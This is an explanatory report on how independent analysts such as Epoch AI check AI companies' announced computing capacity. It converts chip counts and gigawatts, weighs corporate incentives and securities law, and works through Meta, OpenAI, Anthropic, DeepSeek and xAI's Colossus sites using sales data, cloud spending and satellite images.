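# Announced AI cluster sizes and independent estimates of AI companies' computing capacity

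## What an announced figure counts, and what the company gains by it

AI computing capacity is the quantity of specialized chips that a company can use to train and run AI models. Most of these chips are GPUs, processors sold mainly by Nvidia. The usual unit of comparison is the H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Companies announce their capacity in chips, gigawatts of electricity or dollars. Outside analysts estimate it from chip sales, satellite images, permits and financial filings, and their estimates do not always match the company's figure.

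In January 2024 Meta, the owner of Facebook, said it would have 350,000 H100s by the end of the year. In September 2024 Elon Musk posted that his company xAI had 100,000 H100s "online" at Colossus, its site in Memphis, Tennessee (Hetzner, *Elon Musk's just fired up Colossus*, 2024). In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on US data centers over four years. The first figure is a company-wide total, the second is for a single site and the third is for a building plan, so each needs a different kind of check.

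Forecasters, policymakers and investors all want the true figures. Forecasters use them because the size of the largest training runs depends on how many chips a developer can use. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the research organization Epoch AI projected that, if trends held, in two years the largest run could use the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s. Policymakers have to plan for the electricity (a one-gigawatt site draws about as much as a million US homes), and investors are putting tens of billions of dollars into single sites. Yet as of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered only 46% of deployed AI computing worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

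### Restating the claim

The first step in any check is to rewrite the announcement as a quantity, a stage, a place and a date.

Chip counts are hard to compare because chips differ so much in speed. Analysts therefore convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would match a set of chips in peak 8-bit operations per second:

H100e = total peak 8-bit operations per second / (1.979 × 10^15)

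A chip's rating in H100 equivalents (H100e) is its speed divided by that of one H100, about 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second. Nvidia's data sheet lists twice that speed, 3.958 × 10^15, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros and that most training runs do not use. A GB200-type chip, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, has a comparable speed of about 5 × 10^15, or 2.53 H100e, so a site with 110,000 of them has about 278,000 H100e. Using the sparse figure for the new chip and the ordinary one for the H100 would double that total. The measure covers only peak arithmetic speed and leaves out memory and networking, which matter a good deal in practice.

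Even the raw count can be ambiguous. Strictly speaking, a GB200 is a "superchip" that joins two B200 GPUs to a conventional processor. "50,000 GB200s" can therefore mean either 50,000 GPUs (about 126,000 H100e) or 50,000 superchips with 100,000 GPUs (about 253,000 H100e). The name of the GB200 NVL72 server adds to the confusion because the 72 refers to its GPUs, not its 36 superchips. In Epoch AI's experience, industry sources who write "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 GPUs, but its analysts cross-check each case. The count of 300,000 GB200s in The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly turns to Oracle* is ambiguous in the same way, and the two readings differ by about 760,000 H100e.

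A figure in gigawatts can also refer to server power, IT power or facility power. Server power is the peak power of the AI servers alone. IT power adds networking and storage, and Epoch AI calculates it by multiplying server power by 1.14. Facility power adds cooling, electrical losses and lighting. Epoch AI calculates it by multiplying IT power by the site's peak power usage effectiveness (PUE), which it sets by default at 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

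The number of chips a gigawatt can support varies widely depending on whether it measures server, IT or facility power. For a chip rated at 1,200 watts, using Epoch AI's factor of 1.74 to convert chip power to IT power, one gigawatt supports about 546,000 chips if it measures server power, about 479,000 if it measures IT power, and about 342,000 if it measures facility power, at the 1.4 ratio of facility to IT power. Cost per gigawatt also depends on which power is counted. Epoch AI estimates $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power but typically $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power.

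After the quantity comes the stage. Chips can be at any of seven, and announcements often leave out which.

| Stage | What has happened | What outsiders can look at |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | The company has stated an intention or applied for permits | Permits, tax agreements |
| Financed | The company has the money or firm commitments for it | Loan documents, filings |
| Ordered | A supplier has accepted the order | Statements by buyer and supplier |
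| Delivered | The supplier has handed over the chips | The supplier's revenue |
| Installed | The chips are in racks at the site | Cooling equipment in satellite images, an indirect sign |
| Operational | The chips have power and cooling and can run jobs | Power supply, thermal images |
| Used for one training run | The chips work together on a single model | Mostly the company's own account |

The stages do not always come in this order. Industry analysts at SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia had allocated chips for Colossus 2, xAI's second site, before xAI had raised the capital to buy them. Plans can also be delayed. Epoch AI found that in January 2025 Microsoft paused construction on the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin.

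Delivery delays are a common source of error in estimates based on chip sales, which can exceed operational capacity even when the sales data are correct. Chip vendors book revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler. The servers then have to reach the buyer, and installation can take further weeks or months, as Epoch AI notes in the guide to its database of chip owners.

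A count of operational chips may also overstate how much work they do. The technology news site The Information reported that xAI had around 500,000 Nvidia GPUs but a low "model FLOPs utilization", the share of the chips' peak computing power that its jobs used. Training comes in bursts, with quiet periods while researchers study the results. Few companies devote all their chips to one model. Google divides its chips among its AI laboratory, other products and cloud customers, so its total is a poor guide to the size of its next training run.

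OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the computing they use from companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google, and Epoch AI assigns rented chips to the cloud company. Adding OpenAI's announced capacity to Microsoft's may therefore count the same chips twice. A company may also rent out a whole site it owns. Sherwood News reported in 2026 that Anthropic had agreed to buy the bulk of the computing at Colossus, and *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, from the newsletter Measured AI, describes xAI as renting out all of Colossus 1 to rivals.

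The place and date attached to an announced figure can be unclear. A cluster is a set of chips on one network that can work on one job, but companies often use the word for a whole site, and one name can cover several sites. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, and its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) uses "COLOSSUS II" for data centers in both Memphis, Tennessee, and Southaven, Mississippi. Large sites also open in phases, which companies do not always announce. In November 2025 Epoch AI forecast that Fairwater's first phase would start operating in March 2026 and the whole site in September 2027. By that forecast, counting the full capacity from the first date would be a year and a half too early.

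### Who is speaking, and to whom

A high figure helps a company raise money, and it needs a lot because capacity costs about $38 billion a gigawatt. A high figure can also help with hiring. According to the aggregator Particle News, Musk was replying to an employee's recruitment message when he posted his prediction that xAI would have more AI computing power than everyone else combined within five years. Companies may also want to impress suppliers, since Nvidia has to decide which buyers get scarce chips and may prefer those that look ready to power them, though this motive is an inference and hard to document.

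The effect on rivals is better documented. Days after Musk's post, Semafor's *Elon Musk is winning the AI race* (2024) cited a report in The Information that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told some Microsoft executives he worried xAI could soon have more computing power than OpenAI. Microsoft was then OpenAI's main supplier of computing power, and The Decoder later linked the same worry to OpenAI's decision to look to Oracle for more. The Information also reported that employees of a competing data center company flew over Memphis in a propeller plane to photograph the site. It is less clear that xAI gained from this, since a rival who believes a large number may respond by buying more chips.

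Companies also have reasons to keep capacity quiet. Kainz (2025), in *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans*, reported that NBC News reviewed more than 30 data center proposals in 14 states and found that in most of them local officials had signed nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) and dealt with what appeared to be shell companies. In Virginia, researchers found such agreements in at least 25 of the 31 projects they surveyed, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026).

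Companies keep their data center plans secret partly to get better terms. A landowner who knows that the buyer is among the world's richest companies can hold out for more money, and a town that does not know which other towns are competing has less bargaining power when it negotiates tax breaks. Saxena (2026), in *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?*, adds that developers want to hide their prospective tenants, financing and engineering plans, some of which may contain trade secrets.

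Local opposition is another reason for secrecy. The official who handled a proposal in Mason County, Kentucky, told Kainz that if he spoke openly it would become "a huge mess" on Facebook and the company would not want to deal with it. He had some grounds for concern. After public outcry, the city council in Tucson, Arizona, rejected an Amazon project, and the backers of another project in Saint Charles, Missouri, withdrew. WPR reported that officials in Beaver Dam, Wisconsin, kept a Meta data center hidden for more than a year.

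Regulation gives a company a reason to look small. An environmental group in Minnesota told Kainz that cities there had put data centers through reviews meant for projects the size of a strip mall, often without using the words "data center". Export controls give a stronger reason, since a Chinese company with smuggled Nvidia chips cannot easily announce them. Epoch AI has to estimate those chips separately from official purchases.

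This secrecy extends to the records that independent estimates depend on. Many of the agreements NBC News obtained commit local governments to disclose as little under public records laws as they legally can. Some of the largest builders have said they would stop using NDAs with local governments: Microsoft in March 2026, Amazon in October and OpenAI in November. But Saxena points out that the pledges do not always cover partners and contractors, and an OpenAI project in Wisconsin is still subject to two confidentiality agreements that its partners signed.

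There can be good public evidence of a project's size even when the company is secretive about it. In Mason County, the company's name stayed hidden and the state's records law protected the documents residents requested from disclosure, but records from the regional power cooperative showed a new customer asking for enough transmission to serve a 2.2-gigawatt data center by 2031. In Memphis, Musk was soon publicly advertising the size of xAI's Colossus site, even though, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen, the company had bound local officials to NDAs over it.

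### What a false statement costs

A speaker's legal exposure depends on the channel and on whether the statement is about the past, present or future. Rule 10b-5, the general US rule against securities fraud, can apply to a social media post, an earnings call or a filing if the statement concerns the purchase or sale of securities. According to The National Law Review, the plaintiff must prove intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud.

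Misleading posts can be expensive under this rule. In March 2026 a San Francisco jury found Musk liable for misleading Twitter's shareholders with two tweets during his purchase of the company, and the plaintiffs' lawyers put the damages at about $2.1 billion, according to OPB's *Jury finds Elon Musk misled investors during Twitter purchase* (2026). The jury did not hold him liable for a remark on a podcast. Twitter had public shareholders who sold their shares relying on his tweets, but xAI was a private company in 2024. The people best placed to sue over a false post about Colossus were therefore its private investors, a much smaller group with less reason to go to court.

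Public companies face more potential plaintiffs but get a protection that private ones do not. Under the safe harbor in the U.S. Code, a private plaintiff cannot win a suit over a "forward-looking statement", such as a plan or projection, if the company labeled it as one and attached meaningful warnings. The plaintiff also loses without proof that the speaker actually knew the statement was false. On an earnings call, an executive can meet the warning requirement by saying that the statement is forward-looking, that results might differ materially, and that a readily available document lists the risks. The safe harbor does not require the company to update the statement later. A public company that misses its predicted year-end chip total therefore faces little risk from shareholder lawsuits, unless shareholders can show that its executives knew the prediction was false when they made it.

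The safe harbor can protect a projection such as "We will have 350,000 H100s", but not a statement of present fact such as "100,000 H100s are online", which a court could test. In a 2001 survey of rulings, the law firm Paul, Weiss counted fourteen cases within fifteen months in which courts refused the safe harbor because the statement concerned present or historical fact.

A registration statement, the document with which a company offers securities to the public, carries the heaviest liability. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, buyers can sue over a material falsehood in it without proving culpability, although defendants other than the company can argue that they took due care (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Supreme Court's Omnicare Decision Muddies Section 11 Opinion Liability Standards*, 2015). The U.S. Code also excludes initial public offerings from the safe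 harbor. These stricter rules apply to SpaceX's 2026 filing, which covers Colossus.

The stricter rules for filings lead to careful but not always informative wording. SpaceX calls Colossus II part of a "gigawatt-scale" cluster, and its glossary defines the term as infrastructure "designed to" generate, transmit or consume about a gigawatt or more. A site that draws half a gigawatt today could meet that definition. Readers can trust a filing more than a post, but they still have to work out what stage the project has reached.

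Shareholders have begun to sue over capacity claims. The D&O Diary (2026) reported that in January 2026 a shareholder sued CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, alleging that the company had overstated its ability to meet customer demand and understated the risk of relying on a single data center supplier. These allegations are no better evidence of CoreWeave's capacity than the company's own statements.

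### Motive and evidence

A company's incentives can explain why an announced figure might be wrong, but they do not show that it is. Most of these companies have reasons both to exaggerate and to conceal their capacity, so it is often unclear from incentives alone whether an error would make the figure too high or too low. When Semafor doubted Musk's claim in September 2024, the argument that mattered was that the site probably lacked the electricity to run all 100,000 GPUs at once, which would have been just as strong an objection if Musk had nothing to gain.

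Motive is more useful for judging which records to trust. A large power figure in an application for an air quality permit, where it invites scrutiny and opposition, is more credible than the same figure in a recruitment post. But permits describe plans, which can change, and Epoch AI warns that the capacity of the backup generators they list is sometimes well below a site's peak power, increasingly so at the largest AI data centers.

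## Checking a company-wide total: Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek

A company-wide total covers chips in many buildings, some of them rented, so analysts can't check it by photographing a single site. Instead, they use the data center revenue Nvidia reports every quarter to estimate how many chips it sold and who bought them.

### From Nvidia's revenue to one buyer's chips

Epoch AI published a worked example for early 2022 to mid-2024. The numbers are old, but they show the steps:

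1. Add up Nvidia's data center revenue. Over those ten quarters it came to $111 billion.
2. Take out what is not chips. Epoch AI attributed 80–85% of the revenue to AI chips and the rest to networking equipment, which left around $90 billion.
3. Divide by the price of a chip. Epoch AI treated the 2022 sales as A100s, the H100's predecessor, at $10,000 to $15,000 each, and later sales as H100s at $20,000 to $40,000. The result was roughly 3 million H100e.
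4. Allot the chips to buyers according to their shares of Nvidia's revenue.

The estimated number of chips depends on the assumed price. About $80 billion of the chip revenue came after 2022, enough for 4 million H100s at $20,000 each or 2 million at $40,000.

The buyers' shares are also uncertain, because Nvidia does not name its large customers in its filings. For a later estimate, Epoch AI averaged figures from Bloomberg analysts and the market research firm Omdia. The averages through 2024 were 21% of Nvidia's data center revenue for Microsoft, 11% for Meta, and 8% each for Amazon and Google. Nvidia has repeatedly said that its largest cloud customers account for about half of that revenue, which limits the companies' combined share but doesn't show how it is split among them.

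Capital spending provides a rough check on a single buyer's estimated share. Epoch AI raised its estimate of Meta's share from 11% to about 13% for 2025 because, at 11%, Nvidia chips would have been a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending in a year when AI was presumably driving that spending up. The check works less well for Google and Amazon because they design many of their own AI chips, and Amazon's capital spending also includes warehouses.

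Resellers, discounts and delays can all make this method inaccurate. Resellers such as Supermicro can hide who ends up owning the chips. The largest buyers pay less than average per chip, so a company that accounts for 11% of the revenue gets somewhat more than 11% of the chips. Chips also take time to go into use, and because sales are growing so fast, even a short delay leaves a large gap between chips sold and chips operating. Assuming a lag of one quarter, Epoch AI estimated that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e in total by the end of 2025 but that only about 16 million were operating.

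### Meta's 350,000 H100s

In January 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote on Instagram that the company was building infrastructure "including 350,000 H100s by the end of this year", according to Tom's Hardware's *Meta will have 350,000 of Nvidia's fastest AI GPUs*. He put the total, including other GPUs, at almost 600,000 H100 equivalents.

That could mean buying 350,000 H100s during 2024 or owning 350,000 at the end of it. Zuckerberg's later wording suggests the second. On an earnings call soon afterwards, he said "by the end of this year we'll have about 350k H100s" (quoted by Air Street Press). In March, Meta wrote on its engineering blog that its infrastructure would "include" 350,000 H100s by the end of the year.

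Omdia's estimates fit this reading. It estimated that Meta bought about 150,000 Nvidia GPUs in 2023 and 224,000 chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, in 2024. If the 2023 purchases were essentially all H100s, Meta bought about 374,000 Hopper chips over the two years. Epoch AI reads the announcement as a plan to buy 340,000 Hopper chips in 2024 alone, but Omdia's estimate for that year is a third lower. Given what Zuckerberg said on the call, Epoch AI's reading is probably wrong.

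A second method gives a higher number. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 2.7 million Hopper chips in 2024, and Meta's 11% share would be about 300,000. Adding the 2023 purchases gives 450,000. Both methods put Meta's stock above 350,000 and its purchases in one year below 340,000. The methods are not fully independent, because the 11% share is partly based on Omdia's numbers, and Omdia may have taken Meta's public target into account.

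Omdia's total exceeds the target by only 24,000 chips, less than six weeks of purchases at Meta's average rate for 2024. If chips took three months to go into use after being sold, Meta had about 320,000 running at the end of December. So on Omdia's figures, Meta probably owned 350,000 chips by then but may not have had all of them running.

The other 250,000 H100e are harder to check. Nvidia's Blackwell chips are an unlikely source, although Tom's Hardware guessed they would be included, because Nvidia only began selling them around the end of 2024. Meta's own AI chips are also unlikely, because Zuckerberg spoke of "other GPUs" and, in 2024, Epoch AI knew of no public evidence that Meta had deployed them at large scale. The remaining candidates are older Nvidia chips and GPUs from AMD, Nvidia's main rival.

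| Chips | Estimated number | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper, bought 2023–2024 | 374,000 | 1 | 374,000 |
| AMD MI300, bought 2024 | 173,000 | 1.32 | 228,000 |
| Nvidia A100, bought 2022 | 100,000 | 0.32 | 32,000 |
| Total | | | 634,000 |

The AMD count is also Omdia's, and it may be high. AMD's AI chips brought in about $1 billion a quarter in 2024. If half of a year's sales at that rate went to Meta, Omdia's count implies that Meta paid less than $12,000 per chip. That price is low compared with an H100's, but possible for a large early customer. The A100 count is less reliable. It comes from applying Meta's 11% share to the roughly 900,000 A100s that Epoch AI's figures imply for 2022, whereas Meta had publicly described a cluster of only 16,000. The total of almost 600,000 H100e is therefore plausible, but it depends heavily on the AMD count.

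Meta's later disclosures do not show whether it reached the target. The March 2024 blog post described two clusters of 24,576 H100s each, together 14% of the year-end target. In October 2024 Zuckerberg told investors that Meta was training its Llama 4 models on a cluster of more than 100,000 H100s. That sets a minimum of 100,000 but leaves up to 250,000 H100s unaccounted for. At a supercomputing conference that November, a Meta speaker gave the company's holdings as 350,000 H100s and 600,000 H100e. These are exactly the January numbers, and the year was not over, so he may have been repeating the target. Epoch AI believes Meta never confirmed reaching it.

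### OpenAI's gigawatts

OpenAI rents its chips, so a list of Nvidia's buyers mostly shows the companies OpenAI rents from. But OpenAI has disclosed its computing capacity in gigawatts: 0.2 at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), no other leading developer has disclosed its power capacity over time.

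Converting gigawatts into a chip count requires knowing which chips are in use. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), a Hopper chip takes 1,453 watts of IT power, while a GB200, at 2.53 H100e, takes 2,090 watts. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts would therefore power about 1.3 million H100e if it had only Hopper chips, or 2.3 million if it had only GB200s. Epoch AI assumes that the mix of chips OpenAI added each year matched Nvidia's sales mix half a quarter to two quarters earlier. Its estimate for the end of 2025 is 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 million to 2.19 million.

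OpenAI did not specify whether it meant IT power or facility power. Epoch AI assigns a 90% probability to IT power, partly because that usage is more common and partly because facility power would imply a "surprisingly low" total of just over 1 million H100e. The second reason is a little circular, since it relies on a prior belief about the total.

OpenAI's cloud bills provide another way to estimate the total:

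H100e = yearly spending rate / (price per H100e-hour × 8,760)

The 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The spending rate must be the rate on the date in question, which an analyst has to infer from annual totals. For example, Epoch AI inferred a spending rate of $3.58 billion a year for Anthropic at the end of 2024 and a price of $1.95 an hour, which gives 209,000 H100e.

Press reports put OpenAI's cloud spending at $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimates from these figures that OpenAI had 1.64 million H100e at the end of 2025, within 6% of the power estimate. This supports the IT-power reading, although the spending model's range is wide, at 1.14 million to 2.41 million. The two models agree less well for the end of 2024, with estimates of 506,000 H100e from spending and 384,000 from power.

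The spending figures probably also come from inside OpenAI, so the match is better evidence that its numbers are consistent than that they are right. Nvidia's annual report offers a little outside support. It mentions an unnamed "AI research and deployment company", almost certainly OpenAI, whose cloud purchases contributed a "meaningful amount" of Nvidia's revenue. Epoch AI's estimate would make OpenAI's fleet about 13% of all the H100e that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, which is compatible with that description.

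These figures may not include the chips Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models to its own customers. Epoch AI thinks those chips could add as much as 25%.

### A rival's figure for Anthropic

The best-known power figure for Anthropic comes from a memo OpenAI sent its investors in April 2026. In it, OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and that it had 1.9 itself. The memo's subject line was "Compute is the ballgame" (Kim, *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*). Quartz (2026) reported that both companies were moving toward stock market listings and that OpenAI was using the comparison to argue that it had a structural lead.

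By this figure, Anthropic had about 75% of OpenAI's capacity, but its reported cloud spending in 2025 was $6.8 billion, only 42% of OpenAI's. OpenAI's bias does not explain the mismatch. A company boasting of its lead would be more likely to understate its rival's capacity, and correcting for that would raise Anthropic's figure and make the mismatch larger.

Epoch AI suggests several explanations. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, so a full year's spending would understate its December capacity. It may pay less for its chips, since many are Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs rather than Nvidia's. Its chips may do less computing per watt, so 75% of the power would provide less than 75% of the computing. Or the power figure and the cloud bill may cover different things.

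Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, made public in October 2026, allows a partial test of whether its growth came late in 2025. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the company's compute and infrastructure expense as $2.334 billion for the first half of 2025. If the reported $6.8 billion for the full year uses a similar definition, Anthropic spent almost twice as much in the second half as in the first.

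But OpenAI was growing quickly too. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, and *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports $5.6 billion for the second quarter, which leaves about $3.3 billion for the first. That suggests a yearly rate of roughly $12 billion at the end of 2025. If OpenAI's spending grew smoothly, its rate was then about $25 billion. Anthropic's spending would then rise only from 42% to about 48% of OpenAI's, so late growth explains little of the gap.

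Lower efficiency and cheaper chips could explain the rest. Epoch AI assumes that about half of Anthropic's power went to Trainium2 chips, which deliver 754 H100e per megawatt, compared with 977 for its other chips. This brings its estimate for Anthropic to 1.19 million H100e, or 68% of OpenAI's. To have 68% of OpenAI's computing capacity with 48% of its spending, Anthropic would have to pay about 30% less per H100e than OpenAI. That seems possible for a large customer using Amazon's and Google's own chips, though the prices are not public.

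Estimates for individual sites also support a total of this size. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, widely reported to serve Anthropic, had 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025. A site in Mississippi that probably also serves Anthropic had about 200,000. Anthropic also rented large numbers of other TPUs and Nvidia chips, so a total above 1 million is reasonable. Epoch AI's 90% interval is still wide, from 842,000 to 1.72 million.

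### DeepSeek, and the difference between a run and a total

In December 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek wrote in the technical report on its V3 model that it had trained the model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips. The following month SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips, which it shared with its parent hedge fund, High-Flyer. The second number is about 24 times the first, but both can be right, because the first covers only the chips used to train V3 and the second covers all the Hopper chips DeepSeek had access to.

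The DeepSeek and SemiAnalysis figures can both be right because they measure different things. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours, which is 2,048 chips running for about 57 days. It also stated that its cost figure of about $5.6 million left out earlier research and experiments. SemiAnalysis estimated that the company had access to 50,000 chips in total, including those used for experiments, other models and serving users. Training V3 would have used about 4% of them.

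SemiAnalysis also pointed out that the 50,000 chips were not all equivalent to H100s. It estimated that about 10,000 were H800s and 10,000 were H100s, with H20s making up most of the rest. The H20 is a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules, with about 15% of an H100's peak 8-bit speed. The whole stock would then be about 25,000 H100e. This is one firm's estimate, and the V3 report gives no company-wide total to compare it with.

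The same distinction applies to an Anthropic statement from December 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) said that public estimates of the computing used to train Claude models had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) noted that this includes training done after pretraining. A reply pointed out that the largest models could still have used more, because the statement covers only "most" of the models.

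Outsiders cannot check the figure directly, but Anthropic's position on regulation gives it some credibility. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that since June the company has recommended lowering the regulatory threshold to 10^25 operations, which would bring more of its own models under the rules.

The statement is about training runs, so it does not show that estimates of Anthropic's chip count were too high. At a third of peak speed, 1.19 million H100e would perform 10^26 operations in about a day and a half. Anthropic can therefore train below that level and still need a very large fleet for experiments and serving customers. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You put the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

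## Checking a single site: xAI's Colossus 1 and 2

A single site is easier to check than a company-wide total because satellites can photograph it. The chips are indoors, but they turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and a large AI data center needs so much cooling equipment that most of it has to go outside, around the building or on the roof.

### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how to turn a satellite image into an estimate of IT power. An analyst identifies the type of cooling equipment and counts the units and their fans. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, then estimates the capacity of each unit from features such as the number and diameter of its fans. The last step is a formula:

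IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the same equipment has to remove.

At a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-meter fans. The model estimated their total capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

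Most estimates are less accurate than that. Product specifications suggest that the true capacity could be half or twice the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Where Epoch AI had another value for comparison, the model's figure was 77% to 118% of that value, but Epoch AI had tuned the model on the same data, so this range probably overstates its accuracy. More broadly, Epoch AI finds that 80% of its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If it estimates 500 MW, there is therefore an 80% chance that the true value is between roughly 360 and 700 MW.

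Misidentifying equipment can cause a larger error. Epoch AI once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for Microsoft's Fairwater site, an unrealistic figure for a building of its size, because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious outside fans, so the model does not cover them.

If Epoch AI knows the number of chips, it can instead add up their server power and multiply by 1.14. It trusts this method more than the cooling model, but companies seldom publish the chip count. Analysts also look at substations, gas turbines and permits. The power supply and the cooling each limit what a site can run, but neither proves that the chips are there. Epoch AI used the same mix of evidence for Stargate's site in Abilene, Texas.

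These methods work only for sites that analysts have found, which is why Epoch AI's database covers only an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity. Sites under 100 MW are the easiest to miss. Colossus is among the easier sites to study because it is large and its owner advertises it.

### Colossus 1: the first 100,000 GPUs

When Musk posted in September 2024 that 100,000 H100s were online in Memphis, The Information reported that fewer than half of them were running. The power they needed is simple to work out. Nvidia's standard server holds eight H100s and draws up to 10,200 watts, or 1,275 watts per GPU:

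100,000 × 1,275 watts = 127.5 MW of server power

That is about 145 MW of IT power and, at Epoch AI's default ratio of 1.4, about 200 MW for the whole facility.

Later records support Semafor's doubt that the site had enough electricity. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile of the sites' power supply, cites a Memphis utility document showing that the site had 150 MW of grid power in May 2025, eight months after Musk's post. Mobile gas generators, which began arriving in June 2024, had to supply the rest, but it is unclear how much they produced in September 2024. Half the chips would have needed about 100 MW, so The Information's report is plausible, though the power figures do not prove it.

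The timeline in Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) puts 25,000 H100e at the site on August 11 and 100,000 on September 2, the day of Musk's post. The cluster would have quadrupled in 22 days. Epoch AI gives no separate evidence for the September figure and may have taken it from Musk.

The filing for SpaceX's 2026 share sale is much better evidence of the cluster's size, because the company is liable for material falsehoods in it. SpaceX put the cluster at about 100,000 H100s and 130 MW of "compute power", which is close to the 127.5 MW of server power above.

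The filing is weaker evidence of the date. SpaceX wrote that it brought the cluster online in 122 days, without stating when the count began or whether every GPU was running when it ended. Counting from April 24, 2024, when satellite images show construction under way, the 122 days end on August 24. That fits Musk's post, but xAI could also have switched the cluster on in stages. In February 2025 xAI reported running jobs on more than 150,000 GPUs, so the original 100,000 were presumably all working by then. Musk's number was right, but the last of those GPUs may have started running up to five months after his post.

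### Colossus 1: 200,000 GPUs and a customer

According to Musk's breakdown, the site had 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s by that February. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same peak speed, so the total was 200,000 H100e. Epoch AI puts the IT power at 278 MW, which implies about 390 MW for the whole facility.

The grid could supply only 150 MW of that. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis's *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) put the rented gas turbines at the Memphis site at about 240 MW, which brings the total to 390 MW. The exact match is partly luck, since the turbine figure is from seven months later and the ratio of 1.4 is only a default. Still, it suggests that xAI had enough power for 200,000 GPUs, but only because of the turbines on site.

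In July 2025 xAI added 30,000 GB200-type GPUs, which raised Epoch AI's estimate to 276,000 H100e and 340 MW of IT power. The estimate then fell by about a quarter for September and October, because images showed that xAI had removed some chillers before the cooling towers replacing them were finished. It is uncertain whether xAI switched off a quarter of its computing, as SemiAnalysis described the cluster that September as fully operational.

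The best confirmation of the total is Anthropic's May 2026 announcement that it would rent all of Colossus 1, which it described as having more than 220,000 GPUs and more than 300 MW of power. The earlier reports add up to 230,000 GPUs, whose servers would draw about 310 MW. Both figures are consistent with Anthropic's, whether it meant server power or IT power.

Anthropic may have taken these numbers from SpaceX, but it had good reason to check them. According to the filing, as quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity at Colossus 1 and 2, and either party can end the deal on 90 days' notice. Anthropic could therefore leave if it found tens of thousands of GPUs missing. It also seems to have started paying, since The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* reported that one unnamed buyer, apparently Anthropic, accounted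 for 19.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the second quarter.

### Colossus 2: the gigawatt claim

xAI bought a warehouse for Colossus 2 in March 2025. That August SemiAnalysis counted 119 chillers there and estimated about 200 MW of cooling, enough for roughly 110,000 GB200s. SpaceX's filing gave the same number of chips eight months after SemiAnalysis published its estimate, a good result for the cooling method.

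In January 2026 Musk called Colossus 2 the first gigawatt training cluster in the world. Epoch AI disagreed at the time. It could see only about 350 MW of cooling and forecast that the site would reach a gigawatt by May. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), last updated in August, gives a lower figure for January:

| Date | IT power | H100e | What the images show |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 239 MW | 278,000 | Batteries and turbines apparently connected |
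| January 2026 | 239 MW | 278,000 | A new cooling array almost complete |
| April 2026 | 490 MW | 556,000 | That array running, another half built |
| June 2026 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | Cooling for about 850 MW |
| Early 2027 (forecast) | 1,531 MW | 1,824,000 | A third building expected to be complete |

Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus 2 up to June 2026 are only partly independent of SpaceX's own figures. SpaceX listed clusters of 210 and 220 MW at the site and expected a further expansion of more than 400 MW. Counting the expansion as 400 MW, the running totals are 210, 430 and 830 MW. Multiplied by 1.14, these match Epoch AI's estimates of 239, 490 and 946 MW to the nearest megawatt. Epoch AI used satellite images to date the additions and roughly check their sizes. For June, it calculated that the cooling could support about 850 MW of IT power and the turbines about 900 MW, both slightly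 below its estimate of 946 MW.

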